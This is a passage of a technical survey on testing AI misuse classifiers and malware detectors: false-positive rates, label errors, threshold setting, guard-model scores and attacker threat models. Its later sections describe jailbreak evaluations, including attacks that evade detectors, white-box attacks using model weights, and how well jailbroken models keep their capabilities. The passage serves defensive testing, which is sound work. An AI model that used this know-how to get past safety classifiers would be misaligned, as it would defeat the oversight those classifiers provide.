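In *Toward Robust Malware Detection*, Huynh, Huynh and Trinh (2026) combine several of these ideas into a protocol. It requires time-ordered splits, results at an FPR of 0.1% or less, the area under the precision-recall curve, separate results for evasive files, and a checklist on matters such as speed and privacy. They consider EMBER2024 the only public benchmark that meets all five requirements. EMBER2024 meets them only because the protocol doesn't require a realistic share of malware, even though the area under the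 precision-recall curve depends on that share. Its evasive files are also a fixed set, so they can't replace testing against an attacker who adapts to the detector as the budget grows.

### Where requests for testing misuse classifiers come from

A developer testing a misuse classifier can draw on four main kinds of data.

| Data | What it can measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | How often the classifier flags its actual harmless users | Misuse that nobody has recognised |
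| Public chat logs | A false-positive rate that outsiders can reproduce | The habits of another service's users |
| Synthetic requests | Detection of rare harms, rule by rule | How common each kind of request is |
| Harmless requests close to a forbidden topic | Mistakes that affect legitimate specialists | The overall false-positive rate |

*JailbreaksOverTime* describes testing on AI providers' traffic as the most accurate method, but infeasible because of privacy restrictions. Those restrictions limit outsiders more than the providers. Anthropic could search 133 million of its contractors' exchanges for biological misuse, but nobody outside the company can repeat the search or run a rival classifier on the same exchanges.

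EMBER avoided copyright problems by releasing precomputed features and hashes instead of files, but this doesn't work for private conversations. Anderson and Roth acknowledged that without the original files, researchers couldn't use EMBER to test detectors that read raw bytes. Misuse classifiers read raw text, so precomputed features couldn't be used to test them either. Hashes help only because researchers can use them to find the files on VirusTotal, and no public archive holds people's private chats. A classifier that checks answers also needs harmful answers in its test set. Sophos could disarm its malware by changing two fields, but there is no comparable way to disarm an explanation of how to build a weapon.

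A provider could run other developers' classifiers on its own traffic and publish only the rates. Outsiders would then have to trust the provider's labels and its choice of traffic. But private data have an advantage over public data because rivals can't train on them.

Public logs come from particular groups of people. *JailbreaksOverTime* takes its harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with a publicly accessible chatbot. It excludes the harmless prompts in another collection, JailbreakHub, because they came from forums devoted mostly to role-play and world-building. A false-positive rate measured on role-play prompts would be a poor guide to how often a classifier wrongly flags programmers' requests.

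Synthetic requests can cover harms too rare to find in any log. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents, including regulations, company codes of conduct and professional guidelines. They had AI models with little safety training write requests that break each rule, then had the requests rewritten as harmless ones on the same topic. These pairs help a tester find out whether a classifier reacts to the user's intent or only to the topic. The dataset has over 100,000 items.

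Testers should report the false-positive rate (FPR) on harmless requests near a forbidden topic separately from the FPR in overall traffic. Neither rate can replace the other, because an overall average can hide mistakes that fall on a few people. Suppose 1 harmless request in 1,000 is close to a forbidden topic, and a classifier flags 20% of those and no other harmless requests. Its overall FPR is 0.02%, well below a limit of 0.1%, even though it stops a fifth of the specialists' questions.

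### A time-ordered test of jailbreak detection

*JailbreaksOverTime* contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from archived copies of a website where users voted on them. The researchers sampled ten for each day, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes at the time, and paired them with harmful questions. They used the first month of data to train a detector built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, and tested it on the rest.

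| Detection rate at an FPR of 0.1% | Whole test period | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Retrained every week on its own labels | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In the last month, the detector without retraining missed 5.5% of jailbreaks, while the retrained one missed 0.3%. The relative difference is large, but the decline is far smaller than the one Pendlebury and colleagues measured for Android malware. Retraining needed no new human labels, because the detector could use its own verdicts as labels while jailbreaks changed slowly.

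The test probably understates the effect of time. The 3,000 jailbreaks from the website are based on only 76 distinct templates, so many test prompts repeat a template from the training month with a new question attached. Llama-3.2 may also have been trained on some of these jailbreaks, since it came out in 2024, after they had been public for months. Putting the detector's own training data in time order doesn't prevent this.

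The researchers also assume that attackers ignore the detector. When they tried two automated attacks that were absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 9% of the prompts from one and 12% from the other. Newer test data can reveal a weakness only if attackers have already begun to exploit it.

### Who decides what is harmful

Labels on files become more accurate over time, because analysts can run the files and observe what they do, and antivirus companies update their products as they learn more. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier work in which VirusTotal's verdicts settled after about a year. A researcher who labelled the EMBER2024 challenge files on the day they appeared would have wrongly called all 6,315 harmless.

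Whether a request was misuse depends on a written policy and on the user's purpose and the context, which the text may not reveal, so waiting doesn't settle the question. Kang and colleagues point out that a category such as privacy violation means different things on social media and in a human resources department. A request to summarize an employee's sick leave may be reasonable from a manager but not from a stranger who wants to post it online.

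Differences between policies can also look like errors by the classifier. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Meta's classifier LlamaGuard 4 caught 76% of the cybersecurity violations but under 4% of violations of rules based on the EU's AI Act. The detection rate alone doesn't show whether the classifier is weak in that area or enforces a policy that doesn't contain those rules.

Researchers disagree even about what counts as a jailbreak. *JailbreaksOverTime* re-examined 2,674 prompts that JailbreakHub had listed as jailbreaks and kept only 900, about a third. The paper sought universal jailbreaks, and many of the excluded prompts were role-play scenarios written for a single purpose.

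### How label errors limit the measurable false-positive rate

Label errors matter most when the false-positive rate is tiny. Suppose a share *ε* of a supposedly harmless test set is really harmful. If a classifier has a true false-positive rate *f* and detects a share *d* of the hidden harmful items, then

measured FPR = (1 − *ε*) · *f* + *ε* · *d*

A perfect classifier has *f* = 0 and *d* = 1, so its measured FPR equals *ε*. If 0.1% of the "harmless" set is harmful, the perfect classifier has a measured FPR of 0.1%, but all of its apparent false positives are correct detections.

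Contamination at this level is realistic. *JailbreaksOverTime* found 54 jailbreaks (0.27%) among roughly 19,700 WildChat prompts intended as harmless examples. If these had stayed in the dataset, a perfect detector would have shown an FPR almost three times the 0.1% at which the paper reports its results.

Contamination can also reverse a comparison. Take two invented classifiers and a harmless set with *ε* = 0.1%.

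| Classifier | Detection rate | True FPR | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| B | 40% | 0.05% | 0.09% |

B raises five times as many false alarms as A, but its measured rate is slightly lower only because it misses more of the hidden misuse.

Hidden harmful items cause a bigger problem when the FPR target is strict. To keep the measured FPR at or below a target *t*, a classifier can flag at most a share *t* / *ε* of the hidden harmful items. With a target of 0.01% and *ε* = 0.1%, that share is 10%. If the hidden items resemble other harmful requests, even an excellent classifier would need a threshold so high that it missed nine in ten harmful requests. The effect is smaller if the hidden items are unusually subtle, as they may well be after an earlier filter removes the obvious ones.

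Labeling mistakes in the harmful set distort the results much less than mistakes in the harmless set. If 1% of the requests labeled harmful are really harmless, a perfect classifier's measured detection rate falls from 100% to 99%, which would rarely change a decision.

### Whether anyone can label enough requests

A serious objection to using production-scale data for misuse classifiers is that nobody can label so many requests accurately enough. If a reviewer needs one minute per request, a million requests take nearly 17,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. If the reviewer passes one request in 1,000 as harmless when it is harmful, the resulting set still has *ε* = 0.1%. Malware researchers get most of their labels from dozens of competing antivirus products, but misuse researchers have no comparable source of independent labels.

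To measure the false-positive rate, reviewers need to label only the requests that the classifier flags. At a rate of 0.1%, a million requests produce about 1,000 flags, which take about 17 hours to read at one minute each. The tester divides the number of harmless flagged requests by the number of all harmless requests, which is almost the same as the total when misuse is rare. Harmful requests that the classifier flagged aren't counted as false positives, and those it missed barely affect the result.

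*JailbreaksOverTime* cleaned its harmless data in a similar way. A language model answered every WildChat prompt, an automatic moderation tool identified toxic answers, and the researchers read only the roughly 1,200 prompts that had produced them. This check would have missed jailbreaks that produced no toxic answer. When comparing two classifiers, reviewers have to read the prompts flagged by either one, ideally without knowing which classifier flagged them. If they read only one classifier's flagged prompts, the other's correct detections of misuse hidden in the harmless data will still count as false positives.

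Using several annotators can reduce the effect of individual mistakes and show where people disagree. Malware researchers usually discard the disputed cases. Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, which made up about 13% of their source collection. Discarding disputed requests would make a test of misuse classifiers too easy, because legitimate specialists often ask the kind of question that reviewers disagree about. A tester could instead report the false-positive rate twice, with and without the disputed requests. If the rate is 0.05% without them and 0.20% with them, most of the apparent false positives reflect disagreement about policy.

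Agreement among annotators is also weak evidence if they aren't independent. Joyce and colleagues required five antivirus products with no known relationship because some companies license each other's technology or share data. Using several copies of one AI model as annotators would have the same weakness, and so might using human reviewers trained on the same flawed instructions.

Narrower policies make labels easier to agree on. Reviewers will agree more often about whether a request asks how to make a substance on a given list than about whether it would help someone do serious harm. But under such a list, dangerous requests about unlisted substances count as harmless, so a classifier that flags them gets a worse score. A narrow policy is therefore better for testing whether a classifier enforces a specific rule than for measuring how much harm it prevents.

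These replies largely answer the objection for false positives. A developer can measure the false-positive rate on millions of real requests, down to the level where reviewers stop agreeing about the flags. If reviewers dispute flags on 0.01% of harmless traffic, nobody can tell whether the classifier meets a limit of 0.001%. The replies don't answer the objection for detection, because reviewers who read only flagged requests never see the misuse that the classifier missed. Finding all the misuse in ordinary traffic would take a better detector than the one under test, so testers have to measure detection mainly on harmful requests that they wrote or collected for the purpose.

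## Setting the threshold and checking the false-positive rate it gives

With harmless and harmful data in hand, a tester can turn a target false-positive rate (FPR) into an actual threshold. The procedure is short:

1. Train the detector on one set of data.
2. Score a separate set of harmless examples, the validation set, and choose the threshold that flags the target share of them.
3. Freeze the detector and the threshold.
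4. Run the frozen detector on test data that played no part in the first two steps.
5. Report the detection rate and the realised FPR together.

With a million harmless validation files and a target false-positive rate of 0.01%, step 2 means sorting the scores and placing the threshold between the 100th and 101st highest.

### Reading the threshold off the test set

Nguyen and colleagues found that malware researchers had been skipping the second step. Researchers usually drew the ROC curve for the test files, found the desired FPR on it and reported the detection rate at that point. Every earlier study Nguyen and colleagues knew of either did this or didn't explain how it chose the threshold.

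The shortcut assumes that the detector's owner already knows how future harmless files will score. It also makes the realised FPR equal the target by construction, so the test can't reveal whether a detector would exceed its FPR limit. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two methods on three combinations of detector and data. The relative error in the detection rate at a given FPR could exceed 30%, and it generally grew as the FPR fell. It was smallest for the neural networks on the Sophos data, which had 2.5 million validation files, enough to set the threshold precisely. With smaller validation sets, the errors grew and the lowest FPRs became impossible to estimate.

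Other choices can leak information from the test set in the same way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's misuse classifiers, some of which take a weighted average of two models' scores. In one experiment, the researchers chose the weights that let the fewest attacks through on the test set itself. This probably did little harm, because equal weights worked almost as well for the best pair of models.

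The detection rates given earlier for the Sophos files came from the correct procedure. This table adds the actual false-positive rates and a score, *C*, explained below.

| Detector | Target FPR | Realised FPR | Detection rate | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 1% | 1.175% | 80.6% | 0.63 |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 0.1% | 0.149% | 52.6% | 0.03 |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 0.001% | 0.0004% | 9.9% | 0.10 |
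| Neural networks | 1% | 0.866% | 97.8% | 0.98 |
| Neural networks | 0.1% | 0.097% | 94.4% | 0.94 |
| Neural networks | 0.001% | 0.0004% | 80.2% | 0.80 |

At a target false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, the decision trees wrongly flagged about 4,230 harmless files when the limit allowed about 2,830, even though the researchers had left a margin by aiming for 90% of the target on the validation files. With this many files, chance can't account for the excess. The harmless test files probably differed from the validation files in some way that raised the trees' FPR but hardly affected the neural networks'. A study that set its thresholds on the test set would have reported an FPR of exactly 0.1% for both.

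### One score for two numbers

To rank detectors that miss their targets by different amounts, Nguyen and colleagues subtract a penalty from the detection rate:

*C* = detection rate − max(realised FPR − target FPR, 0) / target FPR

Their example is a detector that catches 90% of malware at a realised FPR of 0.11%. If the target was 0.1%, the excess is a tenth of the target, so *C* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the target was 0.01%, the excess is ten times the target, so *C* is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1.

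The penalty implicitly sets how many false alarms count as much as one missed harmful request. Take the earlier example of 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Exceeding a 0.1% false-positive target by a tenth adds 1,000 false alarms and lowers *C* by 0.1, as much as missing 10 more harmful requests would. A miss therefore counts as 100 false alarms. With a target of 0.01%, exceeding it by a tenth adds only 100 false alarms, so a miss counts as 10. Anyone who fears a catastrophe would give a miss more weight than that, and it's odd that a miss should matter less because the target is stricter.

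A detector that flags nothing also gets a *C* of 0, which is better than −9.1. In the study, a logistic regression model that called every EMBER2018 file harmless at a target FPR of 0.01% outscored three adjusted versions of itself. Nguyen and colleagues comment that using it would be the same as having no antivirus installed. For a misuse classifier, it seems better to report the detection rate and the realised FPR separately and let readers weigh the two themselves.

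In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of error rates on validation data, rather than fixing a target FPR. They openly state the weights, which were 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions.

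### What an ensemble adds

The five models in each of these detectors differ only in their random seed. Averaging them into an ensemble barely changes the usual measures, such as AUC, which averaged 0.9975 for a single neural network and was 0.9983 for the ensemble. But at a realised FPR of 0.001%, a single network caught 69% of the malware on average, and the ensemble caught 80%. A plausible reason is that a few harmless files with unusually high scores determine a strict threshold, and all five networks rarely give such a file an equally high score.

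Nguyen and colleagues also adjusted each file's score according to how unsure the models were and how much they disagreed. At a target FPR of 0.1%, one version of this adjustment lowered the decision trees' realised FPR from 0.149% to 0.097% and raised their detection rate slightly, to 53.4%. The adjustments helped the neural networks less. At the strictest target, their detection rate rose from 80.2% to at most 80.5%.

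### How many harmless examples a test needs

Suppose a detector flags none of *n* independent harmless examples. If its true FPR were *f*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *f*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so the result rules out any higher FPR with 95% confidence. To support a claim that the FPR is at most 0.01%, a tester needs 30,000 harmless examples with no false positives. One false positive among the 30,000 would raise the upper bound to about 0.016%, which is too high to support the claim.

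Measuring the false-positive rate (FPR) takes far more data than bounding it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a result is unlikely to be accurate if the test set size times the target FPR is below 100. With 100 expected false positives, the measured count will usually be between 80 and 120, so the measured rate will usually be within about 20% of the true rate.

| Target FPR | Harmless examples to bound it, with no false positives | Harmless examples to expect 100 false positives |
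|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10 million |

By this rule, even the Sophos test set is too small for a target of 0.001%, because a classifier with that rate would flag only 28 of its 2.8 million harmless files. The neural networks flagged 12. If the files are independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0002% to 0.0007%, which is an imprecise measurement but good evidence that the rate is below the target.

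Tests of misuse classifiers are often much smaller. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports an FPR of 0.2% for a classifier trained on prompts from Taiwan. Only about 532 of the 665 test prompts were harmless, so the 0.2% is a single false positive, and the true rate could be as high as 1%. The test gives stronger evidence that the classifier has a lower FPR than Qwen3Guard in its stricter setting, which wrongly flagged 21 of the same prompts.

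The threshold also needs a margin. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets and for each chose the threshold that kept the FPR on that data set at or below 5%. The true FPR was above 5% in about half of the cases. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several divisions of the data, did no better.

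Their remedy is to let fewer harmless examples through in validation than the target would allow. Sort the *n* harmless scores and consider the *k*-th lowest as a threshold. For a target *α*, the chance that the true FPR exceeds *α* is at most

*v*(*k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − *α*)^*j* *α*^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. The tester picks the smallest *k* for which *v*(*k*) is at most some tolerance *δ*, such as 5%. For a target of 0.01%, this works out as follows.

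| Harmless validation examples | Flagged at exactly 0.01% | Flagged with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 million | 100 | 83 |

A small validation set therefore lowers the detection rate, because the tester has to set the threshold higher than a larger set would require. Below a certain size, no threshold chosen from the harmless scores is safe. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that if the highest harmless score can't guarantee the false-positive limit as a threshold, no lower score can. The software package in *HNPclassifier* (2026) checks a condition of this kind, which in the simplest case is *n* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*). For a limit *α* of 0.01% and a tolerance *δ* of 5%, this again gives about 30,000 harmless examples.

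### Many messages from one user

All of these calculations assume independent examples. Messages from one user aren't independent. A virologist whose first question sets off the classifier will probably set it off again, just as the same 58 Office documents kept setting off a malware detector in the study by Raff and colleagues. If each user contributes *m* messages and the correlation between false positives within a user is *ρ*, then *n* messages carry about as much information as

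*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*)

independent ones. Take a million messages from 10,000 users, 100 from each, with a correlation of 0.1. They're worth about 92,000 independent messages, which is too few to measure an FPR of 0.01%. With a correlation of 1, they would be worth only 10,000.

Chu and colleagues removed repeated prompts from one of their sources, a log of conversations with a Taiwanese assistant, because users often resubmit a prompt to get a different answer. This cut the log from about 25,000 entries to 21,012. But removing exact duplicates still leaves ten differently worded questions about the same virus, and it hides the annoyance of a user whom the classifier blocks ten times for the same prompt.

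It is better to keep all the messages and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole users. The tester draws users at random with replacement, recomputes the FPR from all their messages, and repeats this many times to see how much the FPR varies. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) similarly resamples whole tasks. Its test cases come from AI agents carrying out simulated office and banking tasks, and one harmless moment can serve as the comparison for many attacks. A tester should also put all of a user's messages in either the validation data or the test data. Otherwise, the threshold will be partly fitted to users who also appear in the test data.

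### Getting a score from a model that answers in words

A malware detector produces a number, so choosing a threshold is straightforward. Many misuse classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained to judge requests or answers, and they reply with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". As *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) explains, they don't directly output a probability for each class. A verdict alone gives one detection rate and one FPR, with no threshold to adjust. Qwen3Guard adds a third verdict, "controversial", which users can count as either safe or unsafe. In the tests by Chu and colleagues, counting it as unsafe tripled the FPR.

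A finer score comes from the probabilities the model calculates before it writes its verdict. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Chu and colleagues take the probability *p* of the verdict the model chose and set the score to *p* if the verdict is "unsafe" and 1 − *p* if it is "safe". A prompt that the model calls safe with 97% probability gets a score of 0.03. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, take the probabilities of both "safe" and "unsafe" and rescale them to add up to 1.

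Some scores obtained this way are not usable at a low FPR. Chegini and colleagues tested guard models with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning generally made the models more accurate, but it reduced detection at a strict threshold. At an FPR of 1%, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1 even when the model was wrong. In one example, the model's estimate of the probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

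When many scores are at the extremes, the tester can't adjust the threshold finely. If 3% of harmless requests score exactly 1, the classifier must flag all of them or none, so no threshold gives an FPR of 1%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that had 99.8% of its scores at zero or one and kept only about a tenth of its recall at an FPR of 1%. Rounding makes this worse because it can turn different probabilities very close to 1 into the same score. Kale and Vishwanath keep them distinct by storing scores as logits, the logarithm of the odds.

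Asking a model how confident it is doesn't give a reliable score for setting a low-FPR threshold. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B state its confidence from 0 to 100. Without reasoning, this score caught an average of 10.0% of unsafe texts at an FPR of 1%, compared with 30.6% for token probabilities. On several datasets it caught none, apparently because the stated values were too coarse to set a precise threshold.

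A classifier's scores don't have to be correct probabilities to work at a fixed FPR, because only their order matters. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard ranks examples well but is often wrong with more than 90% confidence. Its scores are still usable if a tester chooses the threshold from validation data, but they are too unreliable for a developer to apply the cost rule directly and flag everything with a misuse probability above 0.001%.

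An outside tester may not see the classifier's scores. If a commercial service shows only whether it blocked a request, the tester can measure only one point on the curve, at an FPR the provider chose.

### False positives per token, message, conversation or user

An FPR of 0.1% means something different for tokens, messages, conversations and users. If each of *m* harmless messages independently has a chance *f* of setting off the classifier, the chance of at least one false positive is

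1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

| FPR per message | Conversation of 50 messages | Conversation of 200 messages | User with 20 messages a day for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 18.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 51.8% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 7.0% |

Even at an FPR of 0.1% per message, nearly every regular user would trigger a false alarm within a year. When false positives cluster, fewer conversations contain one, but the affected conversations contain more of them. With or without clustering, the share of conversations with at least one false positive can't exceed *m* · *f*, where *m* is the number of messages per conversation and *f* is the FPR per message.

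A developer who wants at most 0.1% of 200-message conversations to contain a false alarm would need an FPR of about 0.0005% per message if errors were independent. Measuring the conversation rate directly is safer because it requires no assumption about how errors cluster within a conversation. The tester gives each harmless conversation the score of its highest-scoring message and chooses the threshold from those scores. This takes about 100,000 conversations for 100 expected false positives, which is about as much data as the per-message test would need.

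The same arithmetic applies within a single answer. Anthropic's classifiers can block an answer midway, so a long answer offers many chances for a false positive. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the score over neighbouring tokens, so that an isolated spike is less likely to stop the answer. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) scores a whole response by its highest token score, and gives separate FPRs for queries and responses.

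Kramár and colleagues show that a threshold can fail badly when inputs get longer. One of their probes has 20 components and adds up the highest token score that each finds in the prompt. At the same threshold, it flagged 1.12% of short harmless prompts and 82.14% of harmless prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. A probe that averaged over all tokens flagged only 0.5% of the long harmless prompts, but missed 99.1% of the attacks in long prompts because the harmless text diluted them. The probe the researchers selected takes averages over short stretches of text and uses the highest average. It flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts and missed 3.0% of the long attacks.

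No general formula converts the FPR for one unit into the FPR for another, because the classifier also has different material to judge. Kang and colleagues ran Bedrock Guardrail, a commercial classifier, on requests alone and on whole conversations. For test cases based on the American Bar Association's rules, the FPR was 10.8% on requests and 4.3% on conversations. For cases based on the California bar's rules, it was 2.0% on requests and 4.0% on conversations.

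### When live traffic differs from the validation data

A threshold can have a higher false-positive rate on a different kind of traffic, however large the validation set is. In an earlier example, thresholds that flagged 1% of one set of ordinary chats flagged up to 3.6% of another. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a threshold chosen on one collection of conversations flagged all 120 ordinary chat sessions from another.

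The realised FPR can also fall below the target. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the public chat collection. On Anthropic's production traffic, three of their systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of queries. These shares include any correct refusals, so when misuse is rare, the realised FPR is practically no higher than the share refused. Users benefit from the lower rate, but a system that refuses only about a third of the target share could have used a lower threshold and caught more misuse.

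Kale and Vishwanath compared three ways to choose a threshold for prompt injection detectors in an application the detectors hadn't been trained on. The simplest is the default of 0.5, which can flag far too many tool outputs, the texts an agent receives from the tools it uses. Even in familiar applications, a conventionally trained probe with this threshold flagged about 31.5% of them. The other two thresholds were set to flag 1% of normal outputs, one using outputs from the training applications and the other using outputs from the new application. The table shows what percentage of the attacks that fooled the agent each detector caught in new applications. Both detectors were trained on the researchers' improved data.

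| Detector | Threshold from the training applications | Threshold from the new application |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the model's internal activations | 82% | 74% |
| Simple text filter | 38% | 87% |

Which detector performs best depends on the data used to set the threshold. Setting it on the new application's own traffic needed no examples of attacks, so a developer can do the same for a new product before anyone has attacked it. If misuse is much rarer than the target FPR, the developer doesn't need to label the traffic, because almost all of it is harmless.

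Unlike an outside tester, an AI provider can run a new classifier on live traffic without acting on the flags. Anthropic did this with its newest system for a month from December 2025, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. At 10 million requests a day, a provider can collect enough data in one day to test for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. However, that day's users may not be typical, and multiple messages from one person provide less information than the same number of independent messages.

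After launch, the easiest way to spot drift is to track the share of traffic that the classifier flags. At a target of 0.01%, 10 million harmless requests a day should produce about 1,000 flags, and chance alone would rarely move that count by more than about 60. A jump to 1,300 means that something has changed, though the threshold may still be accurate. The cause could be one busy user, a new kind of harmless request or a wave of misuse, and someone has to read a sample of the flags to find out. If the cause is misuse, automatically raising the threshold until the count returns to 1,000 would let more of it through.

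Checking whether the classifier still detects misuse requires testing it on new harmful examples. The number of flags can stay steady even as detection gets worse, because attackers who learn to avoid the classifier aren't flagged.

The developer should choose the threshold again, and check it on later traffic, whenever the scores or the inputs change substantially. New users, a new language or a higher limit on prompt length can change the inputs. Replacing the AI model changes the scores of any probe that reads its activations, even if the probe itself stays the same.

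A new threshold won't always be enough. Of the 21 harmless Taiwanese prompts that Qwen3Guard flagged, 18 concerned politics, including a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. A higher threshold would clear some of these prompts but miss harmful ones on every other subject, so it is better to train on local examples, as Chu and colleagues did. Retraining a detector or hardening it against attacks changes its scores, so it then needs another threshold.

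## Defining the attacker and measuring the attack budget

Once a detector has a threshold with a known false-positive rate, the tester can bring in an attacker. The result depends heavily on what the attacker may know and what resources they may use. A classifier that withstands ten attempts by a student may fail against a specialist who has a month to work on it, and a report could cite both tests as evidence about "robustness to jailbreaks". The tester therefore begins with a threat model, a description of the attacker that specifies five things.

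| | Malware detector | Misuse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One malicious file passes as harmless | One method gets useful answers to most questions in a domain |
| Knowledge at the start | The features and the model, or only the product's name | The classifier's rules and weights, or only what every user sees |
| Feedback after each try | A score, a verdict or nothing | An answer, a refusal or a notice that a weaker model took over |
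| Permitted changes | Any change that leaves the program working | Any wording that still gets a useful answer |
| Budget | For example, 50 changed features | For example, 1,000 requests, $300 or 40 hours |

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. The first two criteria concern the attacker's goal, and the third is close to a budget.

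### One answer or a whole project

The choice of goal can change the result more than anything else in the table. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, links universal jailbreaks to harmful processes that take many interactions with the model, so a tester has to decide what share of requests a jailbreak must work on. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain.

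How useful a 75% success rate is to an attacker depends on whether retrying works. If a project needs 20 answers and each request independently has a 75% chance of getting through, the attacker has a 0.3% chance of getting all 20 with one try each, but a 73% chance with up to three tries each. If the same quarter of the requests fails every time, retrying doesn't help, and the attacker never gets five of the answers. A tester can tell these cases apart by repeating each request and reporting how many never get through.

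### Knowledge and feedback

Security engineers traditionally assume that an attacker knows how a system works. For a misuse classifier, the strongest version of this assumption is that the attacker has the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack using a small open model's weights succeeded on 99% of harmful requests. When the researchers reused the resulting prompts on a larger model, treating its weights as secret, only 15% of the requests succeeded. A developer who keeps the weights secret can fairly test against attackers who lack them, but should also test against attackers who have them if theft or a leak is a serious possibility.

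Feedback is what the attacker learns during the attack. For instance, an attacker who sees a notice that a weaker model has taken over learns that the last attempt failed. The tester should give the simulated attacker the same notices that the product gives its users, because hiding them would overstate the product's security. Revealing the classifier's exact score would understate that security, unless real attackers can get the score too.

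### What an altered file or request must still do

Many malware studies limit changes to a file's features, as in the earlier example of changing 50 out of 2,381. Testing this way is fast because nobody has to build a new file, but many lists of 2,381 numbers don't correspond to any working program. For instance, if some of the numbers are the shares of each byte value in the file, they have to add up to 100%, so an attacker can't raise one without lowering others. A detector may therefore fail a test on a file that no attacker could make.

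A limit on features can also be too strict. A simple edit that takes the attacker a few seconds may change hundreds of features of a real file, far more than a cap of 50 would allow. Because the two kinds of limit allow different attacks, a detection rate measured under one is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate under the other.

When the limit applies to the file itself, the attacker changes actual bytes, so the tester has to check that the altered file still runs and does its damage. One way is to run the original and altered files on an isolated computer and compare what they do. If the altered file crashes, the attack has failed, even if the detector labels it harmless.

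A modified malware file must still run. The equivalent condition for a misuse classifier is that the model's answer must still be useful for the harm. The attacker has no reason to stay close to an original wording, and a cap on changed words would rule out ordinary rephrasing, since two requests can mean the same thing without sharing a word. In the earlier test where the developer declares cake recipes forbidden, a recipe with the right ingredients in the wrong amounts looks like a success to anyone skimming the transcript, but the attacker can't use it to bake the cake.

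### Whether jailbroken answers lose quality

It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon would work, and a tester shouldn't try them out. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in biology and mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of normal accuracy that the attack destroys:

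jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The jailbroken model's accuracy covers only the questions it answered, so refusals don't count as wrong answers. Otherwise, the tax would depend on both how often an attack works and how good the resulting answers are.

The researchers tried eight attacks on three sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some attacks reduced accuracy by almost nothing, while the worst reduced it by up to 92% in mathematics. On grade-school problems, the middle-sized Llama normally got 93.9% right, so losing about 91% of that accuracy left it with roughly 8%. Attacks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Larger models did no better, which suggested that a safeguard might gain some protection by forcing attackers to use methods that make the answers less accurate.

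Later evidence has weakened that hope. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured the models' accuracy on five sets of harmless biology questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning, and even jailbroken it scored higher on every set of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

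The two studies disagree about whether the tax is lower for better models. The later one is the better guide to current systems because its models are far more capable than the Llama models of 2024, and most of its jailbreaks came from people who had been attacking deployed safeguards. Zhu and colleagues also found that weaker models often failed to understand the request in a complicated jailbreak, which likely explains the improvement.

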